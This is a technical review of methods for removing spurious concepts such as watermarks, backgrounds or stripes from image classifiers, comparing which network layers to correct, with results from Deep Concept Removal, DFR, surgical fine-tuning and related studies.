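The classifier's own training also includes a small penalty on large weights, so it only uses weights that help it detect the concept. If the layer contains no linear trace of the concept, the best CAV is zero. Take a layer with one activation, which has one value for images with stripes and the opposite value for images without. With the penalty on large weights that the researchers used in most of their tests (λ = 0.1), the results would be:

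| Activation with stripes | Activation without stripes | CAV | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.63 | 2.67 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The first three rows show the intended effect: the squared length of the CAV shrinks as the activation contains less information about the stripes. The last row shows that the network could also shrink the CAV without removing the concept, by making its activations larger so that the classifier can use smaller weights. Klochkov and colleagues prevent this with batch normalisation, which keeps the activations on a fixed scale.

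They also update the CAV throughout training, because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by encoding the concept in a different direction. They describe the choice of penalty as purely heuristic, so a short CAV doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone.

The "deep" in the title refers to layers before the penultimate one. The paper calls layers nearer the input "deeper", which is the opposite of the usual meaning.

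### Striped digits and the width rule

Klochkov and colleagues first tested the penalty on handwritten digits with stripes in the background. The angle of the stripes depended on the digit, so a network could do well in training using only the stripes. The test images had no stripes.

When the researchers penalised only the penultimate layer, two small networks reached about 98% accuracy on the test images, but a third reached only 84%. The third network's last convolutional layer shrinks the activations from about 14,000 numbers to 3,000, while the same layer in the other two shrinks them by a factor of less than two. Also penalising the third network's widest layer, the second of its four convolutional layers, raised its accuracy to about 98%.

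The researchers suspect that when a layer shrinks the activations, it mixes the stripes with useful features, so removing the stripes afterwards also removes some of those features. They therefore propose penalising the layers whose output is much larger than the next layer's.

The three networks also differ in depth and filter size, with ten, five and four convolutional layers and filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, so the contraction may not explain the failure. In the third network, penalising only the third convolutional layer could also give good accuracy. That layer comes just before the sharp contraction, so this result fits the width rule. It also suggests that penalising the penultimate layer failed because that layer was too late in the network, not because one layer was too few. However, penalising the second and fourth layers together gave the best combination of accuracy and stability.

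The researchers then tried many combinations of layers in a 14-layer residual network. They count layers 4, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 13 as coming before a contraction, although their appendix leaves out layer 11. The "train" and "test" headings in the published table appear to be swapped. According to the text, test accuracy varied greatly, but the numbers under "test" never fall below 90%. In addition, a network that relied on stripes would score close to 100% on the striped training images, not on the clean test images. The selection below corrects the headings.

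| Penalised layers | How many come before a contraction | Accuracy on striped training images (%) | Accuracy on clean test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 8, 11, 13 | 4 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| 4, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 | 6 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| 4, 7, 10, 13 | 4 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| 2, 8, 10, 11 | 3 | 98.9 | 79.8 |
| 5, 6, 7, 13 | 2 | 97.4 | 74.5 |
| 5, 7, 10 | 2 | 100.0 | 50.9 |
| 1, 2, 9, 12 | 0 | 100.0 | 47.0 |
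| 3, 5, 9 | 0 | 100.0 | 19.7 |

The position of the layers matters as well as their number. Penalising four layers gave 90.6% when all four came before a contraction and 47.0% when none did. Every combination in the full table with at least four layers that came before a contraction reached 86% or more. But all of these combinations included layers 7 and 13, so those two layers may account for part of the success. The table has no results for single layers, so it doesn't show whether penalising one would have been enough.

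The examples of the concept can come from a different task. In the third small network, accuracy fell by only about three percentage points when the researchers defined stripes using letters instead of digits.

### Faces, birds and low-level concepts

Klochkov and colleagues also tested the method on tasks in which an unwanted concept usually accompanies one of the classes. The table shows worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and concept. The faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the birds from Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

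| Task | Unwanted concept | Ordinary training (%) | Deep Concept Removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blond hair | Gender | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| Telling waterbirds from landbirds | Background | 85.5 | 68.2 |
| Telling low digits from high ones | Colour | 0.2 | 57.4 |
| Recognising digits | Stripes | 93.0 | 96.5 |

The method helped with faces but did serious harm with birds. The researchers suggest that it removes high-level concepts more effectively because low-level ones are "deeply ingrained in the representations". This doesn't fit well with the simple hierarchy, in which a low-level concept should be easy to remove if the correction starts early enough. However, they penalised the last convolutional layer in each of the last three stages of a ResNet-50 for both tasks, so an earlier layer might have worked better for the backgrounds.

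There are reasons to doubt their explanation. If the penalty had merely failed to remove the background, accuracy should have stayed near 85.5%. The 17-point drop suggests that the penalty damaged useful features or disrupted training. The comparison may also be unfair, because the 85.5% comes from another study. Klochkov and colleagues always reported accuracy after the last epoch, while most competing studies select a model more aggressively. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) reports only 75.8% from ordinary training on Waterbirds, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, so the training setup could explain part of the drop.

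Backgrounds may also not be low-level concepts. A lake or a forest is a scene, which Network Dissection treats as a separate category from colours and textures. Backgrounds may be hard to remove for another reason, such as their availability, meaning how easily a network can pick them up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that a network's reliance on backgrounds depends on both their availability and how well they predict the class. A background that fills most of the picture is highly available even if it is complex.

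The results on coloured digits do not settle the question either. Klochkov and colleagues point out that the method did worse on colour than on stripes, which they consider a higher-level concept. But a quarter of the labels in the colour task were deliberately wrong, so even a network that read every digit perfectly would score only about 75%. The improvement from 0.2% to 57.4% is large, although the results varied widely between runs.

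Wang and Lu provide the strongest evidence that backgrounds are not inherently hard to remove. They trained a small additional network to replace the activations at the background's location with an estimate of what those activations would be without the original background. Doing this at one fixed layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 91.4%. However, their task was easier because the method was given a mask showing exactly where the background was.

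Correcting several layers may help more when there are several artefacts. Wang and Lu also used UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading clues to the type of car. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 68.1% when they corrected only the background, and to 78.3% when they corrected both clues at the same layer. Correcting them at different layers raised it only slightly further, to 80.1%.

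### Is reliance on a shortcut located in one layer?

Another argument for acting at several layers is that the harm from biased training data may be spread through the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* by training some parts of a network on biased data and others on clean data.

Suppose a network trained on clean data has an error of 10% on clean test images, and one trained on biased data has an error of 40%. We can split the network into early and late layers and train two mixed versions:

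- With clean early layers and biased late layers, the error is 25%. The biased early layers therefore account for 15 of the 40 points, because they make the shortcut easier for the late layers to use.
- With biased early layers and clean late layers, the error is 20%. This is still 10 points worse than the clean network, because the biased early layers have lost some useful features.

Tsoy and Konstantinov call these two effects encoding and forgetting. They divided four architectures, including VGG-11 and ResNet-18, into six blocks each. One shortcut they tested was a small digit blended into the corner of each photograph. No single block accounted for all of the encoding or all of the forgetting. Early blocks contributed mostly to encoding the shortcut, and late blocks mostly to forgetting useful features.

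Removing only the watermark's direction will not restore features that the network never learned properly. The experiment measures where biased training damages the network, not whether the direction has to be removed at every block. A correction at one layer could still stop the watermark from reaching the classifier. The pattern also varied considerably between datasets and architectures, and the researchers recommend choosing a strategy for each case.

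Different kinds of shortcut may also show up at different layers. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), probes on the intermediate layers of a ResNet-18 became overconfident when the training images contained artificial shortcuts. The researchers suggest that a diffuse shortcut, unlike a localized one, consists of low-level features, so the network needs little processing to use it. This would explain why a network can use a diffuse shortcut in its early layers, but not why the shortcut would be hard to remove.

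### How a removed concept can return

A projection removes one direction, but other activations may still carry related information. Suppose one activation detects a watermark and another detects rows of dark strokes. After a projection sets the first to a constant, a later layer can still use the second to estimate whether the image has a watermark.

A linear probe can read a concept in a later layer even after LEACE has been applied to an earlier one. Suppose two activations are each either 0 or 1, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is 1, as in the exclusive-or function. If all four combinations are equally common, the mean activations are (0.5, 0.5) both with and without the concept. LEACE only makes these means equal, so it would change nothing. But the next layer can compute exclusive-or with two ReLUs, as in the earlier example with edges, and a linear probe could then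 read the concept there.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this in BERT, a language model that predicts words in a text. The researchers removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from one layer at a time. They trained a linear classifier to identify the part of speech, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this until linear classifiers could no longer identify it. They then trained new classifiers on all the later layers.

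Removing the property at one of the first seven layers made probes at later layers only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual, so BERT had largely recovered it. Removing it in the second part of the network lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points. This suggests that an early removal can be less permanent because more layers remain to undo it.

Less of the part-of-speech information returned when the researchers hid the word itself from BERT. After removal at the second layer, the later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy. Perhaps BERT can infer the part of speech again from a visible word, but has less information to use when the word is hidden. If so, how much of a concept returns depends on what other information is available, as well as on the layer.

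*LEACE* removed information about parts of speech from single layers of BERT and measured the effect on word prediction. The effect was largest at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers. With the older method of repeated projections, the effect was largest at layer 6. The layer where removing a concept matters most therefore depends on the removal method, and it may not be the layer where the concept is easiest to read.

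It is unclear how far these results apply to images. Wang and Lu applied LEACE at one layer of their image classifiers and then probed the penultimate layer for the background or object. The probe's accuracy fell from 92.4% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, so the concept had not returned in a linear form. But on average, about 28% of the gap remained between the predictions and what they would have been without the concept.

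Wang and Lu conclude that the concept still influenced the network in some other form. That is possible, but their measure cannot distinguish this from LEACE damaging other features, which would also move the predictions away from the target.

In another test, the researchers replaced only the activations at the concept's location with those from a matching picture without the concept. In early layers, this undid most of the concept's effect on the prediction. From roughly 60% of the way through the network, it usually undid little, because information about the concept had spread to other positions. An engineer who corrects only the area around a watermark should therefore do so in a layer before this spread. A correction that covers the whole of a later layer might still work.

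Penalising several layers, as in Deep Concept Removal, makes it harder for a concept to return in a linear form at any of them. Klochkov and colleagues penalised three layers of a ResNet-18 to suppress gender in a network that distinguished photographs of professors from photographs of primary school teachers. The accuracy of a probe for gender at the last layer fell to chance, while probes for youth and glasses became only slightly less accurate. Klochkov and colleagues did not compare this with penalising a single layer.

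They consider the penultimate layer sufficient for the narrower goal of stopping linear classifiers on top of that layer from treating men and women differently. What happens in earlier layers does not matter for this goal if the new images resemble the training data.

### Do CAVs from different layers mean the same thing?

Removing a concept at several layers requires a CAV at each of them, and these may not represent the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding either one has the same effect on the network. Let f be the part of the network between the two layers, a the activations at the earlier layer, and v₁ and v₂ the two CAVs. They are consistent if, for every image,

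f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

A single ReLU shows why this is hard to satisfy. Let v₁ = 1. If one image gives a = 2, adding v₁ raises the output from 2 to 3, so v₂ would have to be 1. If another gives a = −3, the output stays at 0, so v₂ would have to be 0. No single v₂ works for both images. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent CAVs can exist only if f is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. In a real network, f is very unlikely to have this form.

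They also measured the difference between the two sides of the equation for "striped" near the end of a ResNet-50. The difference was smaller for real CAVs than for random directions, so the CAVs were related. But it did not reach zero even when they searched for the best possible v₂, so the CAVs were not equivalent.

The choice of layer can change the conclusion about which concepts a network uses. At one late layer of ResNet-50, stripes appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers showed no such effect. Layers disagreed less often about whether a concept raised or lowered a class score. Across 16 concepts and 6 classes, an average of 93% of the layers with significant results agreed on the direction. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing concept activation vectors (CAVs) at several layers rather than just one.

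He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, respond to the inconsistency by combining the CAVs from different layers:

1. They compress each layer's CAVs to the same length.
2. They train a network to bring CAVs for the same concept closer together and to separate them from CAVs for random images.
3. They merge the results into one global vector and convert it back into a direction for each layer.

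The scores become more stable across layers. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, their standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019. But the training penalises differences between the layers' scores, so this is weak evidence that the layers represent the concept in the same way. A second term in the loss limits the distortion by keeping the new directions close to the originals. Even so, the method could hide real differences between layers, which may matter when choosing where to remove a concept.

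Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about late layers. They measured the fraction of images for which a concept raises the class score, and compared this fraction at the penultimate layer with the fraction at earlier layers. An agreement of 1 means the fractions are equal, and 0 means they are as different as possible. The table gives the average agreement for ResNet-50 with pattern CAVs.

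| Layer | Celebrity portraits | Skin lesions | Artificial shapes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last block | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| Second-to-last block | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 |
| Third-to-last block | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| Fourth-to-last block | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 |
| Fifth-to-last block | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 |

The near-perfect agreement at ResNet-50's last block mostly follows from the architecture. Only averaging and a linear classifier come after that block, and averaging its pattern CAV over all positions gives the pattern CAV of the penultimate layer, provided both are computed from the same images. DenseNet-121 applies another ReLU before averaging, and agreement at the last layer before that ReLU was only 0.200 for the portraits. The high agreement a few blocks earlier in ResNet-50 is more informative, but it did not hold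 for ImageNet, where stripes were the only concept tested.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem. Nicolson and colleagues ask whether two directions have exactly the same effect on every image, and compare scores across much of the network. Aslam and colleagues ask only whether scores near the output match those at the penultimate layer. In most of their tests on ResNet-50, they also find less agreement in layers further from the output.

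Agreement between the scores at two layers is weak evidence that removal will work equally well at both. Because a linear classifier follows the penultimate layer, a concept there raises a given class score either for every image or for none. The fraction of images whose score rises can therefore be 1 however small the increase, and it does not measure how much the CAV overlaps with useful features. An engineer correcting two layers should therefore compute a separate direction for each. The direction for the later layer should be computed from activations with the first correction in place, because that correction changes the later layer's input.

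## Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

Retraining only the final linear classifier is often enough to stop a network from relying on an artefact, if the engineer has enough images in which the artefact and the class are unrelated. The network will still encode the artefact, but if that is acceptable, the engineer doesn't have to choose a layer, and the artefact's complexity matters much less.

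### Reweighting the features

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call this method deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has three steps:

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a small set of images in which every combination of class and artefact is equally common.
3. Discard the final classifier and fit a new one to the penultimate layer's activations for those images, leaving all the earlier layers unchanged.

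In most Waterbirds training pictures, the background matches the bird. Suppose one activation, b, is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and another, g, is 1 for water and −1 for land. If ordinary training produces the score b + 2g, where a positive score means "waterbird", a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network misclassifies it. In the balanced images, the background doesn't help predict the bird, so the retrained last layer gives g a weight close to zero. The two features don't need separate units. If the first activation were b + g and the second were still g, weights of 1 and −1 would recover b.

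Retraining the last layer works only if the network has already learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on pictures in which 95% of the birds had their usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when they tested the same network on birds against plain grey. Even when every training bird had its usual background, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% on the original backgrounds to 94.0% on grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds, which reached 95.5%.

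The table compares DFR with Group DRO, which trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The CelebA task is again to recognise blond hair. All figures are percentages.

| | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: mean | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
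| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

The mean falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where relying on the background usually gives the right answer. Retraining more layers on the balanced images did not help. Retraining the whole last block gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, and training every layer from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%.

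### When the useful features are missing

The Waterbirds result depends on pretraining the network on ImageNet. Without pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 6.9% to 53.9%, although it still reached 85.0% on CelebA.

A simple artefact can also prevent a network from learning the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. A new linear classifier could recognise the vehicle accurately from the trained network's activations when the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training images, but not when it matched in all of them.

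For some features, retraining only the last layer achieves just part of what full retraining does. On images with conflicting shape and texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. The penultimate layer therefore contains some usable information about shape, but the preference for texture is not only in the last layer.

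Information can also disappear before it reaches the penultimate layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted a new classifier to features selected from all the layers, and worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several standard tasks.

### Tuning one block at a time

Other changes in the data call for retraining a different part of the network. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a large dataset and then adapted them to a smaller, slightly different one. They retrained one block of layers at a time and froze the rest. The table shows percentage accuracy on the new data.

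| What changed | Task | Best part to retrain | Before | Best part retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise and other corruptions | CIFAR-10 | First block | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| Blur, noise and other corruptions | ImageNet | First block | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| New subtypes of each class | 17 kinds of animal | A middle block | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| New subtypes of each class | 30 broad categories | A middle block | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
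| Class labels swapped | CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Background no longer predicts the bird | Waterbirds | Last layer | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| Gender no longer predicts hair colour | CelebA | Last layer | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

(The paper describes these figures as averages, but the starting values for Waterbirds and CelebA are below the 50% expected from guessing, so those two rows probably give worst-group accuracy.)

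Some of the gains over retraining everything are small. For the 17 kinds of animal, the gain of 0.4 points is within the margin of error. For CIFAR-10 corruptions, the advantage shrank as the researchers retrained on more images.

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network whose output is v · ReLU(Bx), where B contains the first layer's weights and v the last layer's.

- Suppose a corruption turns every image x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Retraining v may be useless. If A reverses the sign of every input and Bx used to be positive, every ReLU now outputs zero, and so does the network, whatever v is.
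- Suppose instead that the images stay the same but the correct output is multiplied by t. Replacing v with tv solves the problem. Retraining B may be useless. If t = −1 and all the weights in v are positive, the output can never be negative, because a ReLU's output never is.

Retraining all the layers can be worse than retraining only the right one because there are few new images. For example, suppose a network without ReLUs outputs v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃), with v = 1 and b = (2, 3, 0). The correct output is 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃, but x₃ was always zero in the original data. The new data have two examples, one where only x₁ is nonzero and one where only x₃ is.

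1. Retraining only the first layer raises b₃ to 5 and changes nothing else, so the network is now correct.
2. Retraining both layers raises v to about 2 as well, and b₁ falls to about 1 to compensate. Neither example contains x₂, so b₂ stays at 3, and the network's response to x₂ doubles.

Lee and colleagues proved that this kind of forgetting can occur in two-layer linear networks. They also tested it on a 26-layer ResNet by adding noise to the weights of one block. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining the last layer gave only 33.7%. When the noise was in the last layer, retraining that layer gave 91.8% and retraining the first block gave 37.4%. Retraining the last block of convolutions repaired the noisy last layer equally well, so the retrained part need not be exactly the part that was damaged.

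These experiments link the best layer to the stage between pixels and label at which something changed, not to the complexity of a concept. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are whole scenes, and swapping class labels involves no visual concept, yet the last layer was best for both. By the same reasoning, the last layer should be a good choice for a simple watermark that happens to accompany one class, because the error is in the link between the watermark and the label. Following the complexity rule would instead mean changing an early layer. Lee and colleagues did not compare simple and complex artefacts, so their results do not test the two predictions against each other.

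### Using a concept and encoding it

DFR leaves the penultimate layer's activations unchanged, so a probe can detect the watermark as easily as before. P-ClArC and Deep Concept Removal are designed to erase a concept from the activations, and their success depends on how a layer represents it. This difference helps explain why DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds while Deep Concept Removal lowered it. DFR did not have to separate the background from the bird in every activation, and it was trained on balanced pictures from the actual task.

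If a network has only one task, stopping it from using the concept is usually enough, but it may not be if someone will reuse the features. Suppose a hospital trains a network to recognise melanoma and refits the last layer so that rulers in the photographs no longer count as evidence. Another team then uses the same activations to train a classifier for a different disease. If rulers are common in photographs of that disease, the new classifier can learn to rely on them, and the team would need balanced data of its own to prevent this. Neither Kirichenko and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested this kind of reuse, but the risk follows from leaving the activations unchanged. Refitting the last layer also doesn't stop people from reading a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the activations.

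Keeping every feature also has advantages, because erasing concepts in advance could remove features that a later task needs. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer to balanced Waterbirds images, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%.

### What happens with only eight counterexamples

DFR needs images that break the link between artefact and class, and these may be rare. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under this condition, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on five tasks:

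- **Squares:** tell whether a small square is dark or bright. The artefact is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** tell whether a person in a CelebA portrait is smiling. The artefact is the opacity of a watermark.
- **Blond:** tell whether a person in a CelebA portrait is blond. The artefact is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** detect breast cancer metastases in microscope images. The artefact is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
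- **Follicles:** tell whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow. The artefact is its size.

Each of the first four tasks had two versions, with 800 training and 200 validation images per version. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class and 2% of the other had the artefact. In the asymmetric version, half of one class and 2% of the other had it. The rarest combinations of class and artefact therefore had eight training images and two validation images each. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with at least 93 training images per combination.

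The methods were DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). P-ClArC here included retraining the layers after the projection. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to the artefact's direction. CFKD creates the missing images by using a generator to alter each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The table gives the average of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and artefact, as a percentage.

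| | Before | DFR | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
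| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 |

CFKD was best in six of the nine rows, while DFR barely helped in several. The results for worst-group accuracy were mostly similar. On symmetric Squares, CFKD raised it from 1.8% to 88.3%, while DFR raised it only to 4.8%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, DFR had the best average, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 75.6% for Group DRO.

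Delzer and Bender suggest that the last layer may be too late to separate features as simple as the two brightnesses in Squares. Their results for CFKD are evidence against this, because in this study CFKD also retrained only the last layer. The penultimate layer must therefore have contained enough information to classify the squares well, and what DFR lacked was suitable data. (CFKD did have extra help, because the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert.)

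Their other explanation is more convincing. To make the comparison with the other methods fair, they took DFR's balanced images from the original training set, which gave it only 32 images per task, except on Follicles. In most cases the network had already memorised these images, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. DFR worked much better on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

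Delzer and Bender also adjusted the existing last layer, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues discard it and fit a new one, preferably on images that the network has not trained on. Delzer and Bender's study is therefore good evidence that DFR needs new counterexamples, but it only weakly supports the claim that the last layer is the wrong one to change.

All the methods except CFKD also need labels showing which images contain the artefact. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels by clustering heat maps, but got usable ones for only five of the nine datasets. With those labels, RR-ClArC's average on Follicles fell to 68.8%, worse than with no correction.

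### Which layers did tuning select?

For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender tried every position from the input image (layer 0) to the final averaging step (layer 12). Layer 1 is the first convolution, and layers 4 to 11 are the eight residual blocks. This comparison is much finer than that of Anders and colleagues, who tried three layers in VGG-16.

On both versions of Squares, projection worked best at layer 1, as the complexity rule predicts for background brightness. Delzer and Bender consider gender the most complex of their artefacts, so the rule predicts a late layer for Blond. But test accuracy was highest at layer 4 in the symmetric version and layer 6 in the asymmetric one, and the last few layers were among the worst. For Follicles, tuning selected layer 8. Delzer and Bender conclude that the best layer was generally linked to the artefact's complexity, but their results for Blond do not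 fit that conclusion well.

An engineer could not have found all of these layers from the validation images. On asymmetric Blond, layer 1 did best on the validation images, although layer 6 did best on the test images. On symmetric Blond, layer 1 was the worst choice and made the network less accurate than before.

If a group has two validation images, getting one more right raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5. A network that recognises only 40% of such images will get both right 16% of the time. When an engineer tries many combinations of layer and other settings, some will probably look excellent by luck.

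Follicles had more validation images, but tuning still led to a poor choice. The selected CAV came from a linear classifier at layer 8 and gave 76.6% on the test images. A pattern CAV with all other settings unchanged would have given 81.1%.

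## How can the layer be chosen for a given concept?

The safest way to choose a layer is to shortlist a few, remove the concept at each one and compare the results. Receptive fields and probes can shorten the list, but the layer where a probe is most accurate may be a poor place to remove the concept. Some recent methods choose the layer automatically, mostly in models that generate images or video. One of them, for convolutional classifiers, usually found the best layer in small tests.

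### Shortlisting layers

Delzer and Bender note that the CAV usually comes from a late layer, such as the penultimate one. The evidence on early layers is a reason to start with a wider list:

1. Measure the artefact in pixels and check whether it moves. If it moves, drop the layers whose receptive field cannot hold it. In VGG-16, a mannequin head 80 pixels wide fits only from conv4_3 onwards. If the artefact always sits in the same place, keep the early layers, because a CAV can combine fragments from many positions.
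2. Include the layers just before the activations shrink sharply, since shrinking may mix the artefact with useful features.
3. In a residual network, take one layer from each stage, because neighbouring blocks probably hold similar features.

This usually leaves three to five layers. Looking for the layer where the network starts to rely on the artefact may not shorten the list further. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested this with sound recordings in which the background noise was a shortcut. It used the activations at each layer of a small convolutional network to classify the recordings. Accuracy at every layer, including the first, was 5 to 10 percentage points lower for unfamiliar pairings of sound and background than for familiar ones.

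### Checking the direction

At each shortlisted layer, the engineer computes the CAV several times from different samples of images and checks four things.

The classifier used to compute the CAV should separate new images, not just the ones it trained on. In *Probing the Probes*, classifiers trained on 50 images with a concept and 50 without it separated their training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, which was easy because the layer had far more activations than there were training images. Their average accuracy on new images was 81%.

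The CAVs from different samples should also point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. If the similarity is low, the examples do not determine a direction at that layer. High similarity is only weak evidence that the CAVs represent the concept, because they can all be wrong in the same way if every watermarked example is a carton.

As a control, the engineer can remove a random direction instead of the CAV. This should not reduce the network's reliance on the artefact. For a fair comparison, the random change must move the activations as far as the real one does. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually accounts for very little of an image's activations, so just projecting it out would change almost nothing.

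Finally, a map should show that the classifier responds to the artefact itself. *Probing the Probes* describes a simple map whose value at each position in the layer is the sum of the activations there, each multiplied by its weight in the classifier, plus an equal share of the classifier's constant term. These values add up to the classifier's score. If a "car" classifier gives an image a score of 3 and the road contributes 2.5 of it, the classifier is mostly detecting road.

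In a ResNet-50, the maps for "car" often highlighted wheels and road. Those for "building" often highlighted an upper corner of the picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Summing each channel over all positions before training made this mistake much less common.

The engineer can reject a layer if its map is bad, but needs more than a good map to confirm that a layer is suitable, because Dreyer and colleagues found that CAVs pointing in quite different directions can give similar maps. If the engineer can paste the artefact onto clean images, a stronger check is to compare the CAV with the resulting change in the activations.

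### Why separation is not enough

Good separation does not prove that a CAV represents the concept. *Probing the Probes* reports that CAVs trained without any examples of the concept still reached 74% accuracy. Their training examples were images that the original classifier had wrongly accepted, and their average cosine similarity with the original CAVs was 0.62. Much of the original CAVs' accuracy therefore probably came from things that accompany the concept, such as roads in pictures of cars.

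A layer can also encode a concept that the network does not use. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. Two groups of images may be perfectly separable at one layer, but if the biases in the next layer are negative enough, every ReLU there outputs zero for both groups.

Walker and colleagues also tested this on pictures of clothing that they had coloured. When the colours were random, and so useless for recognising the clothes, a linear probe could still read them from a convolutional network's activations. They then trained probes on gradients, the rates at which the sum of the network's outputs changes with each activation. These probes could read colour only to the extent that it helped with the task. Gradients may therefore be a better guide than activations to what a network uses, but Walker and colleagues did not use them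 to choose a layer for removing a concept.

The engineer can also check whether moving the activations along the CAV raises the scores of the classes related to the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, at most layers, moving along a "dog" CAV raised the scores of dog breeds more often than those of other classes, but several late layers showed no clear difference. The researchers suspect that the CAVs at those layers represented dogs poorly, even though the classifiers could separate the images.

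### Testing the removal

The next step is to correct the network at each remaining layer, using the same method and equally careful tuning each time. The test images should include every combination of class and artefact. Worst-group accuracy shows whether the network still depends on the artefact, and accuracy on clean images shows how much the correction harms ordinary performance.

Related concepts need a separate test. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define ideal erasure in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* as reducing one concept's strength to zero without changing any other concept's strength, and note that real methods may fall short of this.

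One way to measure how selectively a correction removes a concept is to take the drop in accuracy for that concept and subtract the average drop for the others, as Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) do for language models in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. Suppose a correction to an image network makes a watermark probe 40 points less accurate and probes for cardboard, tape and printed text 5 points less accurate on average. The score is 35. Drops of 50 and 15 points would give the same score, so it is better to report both drops.

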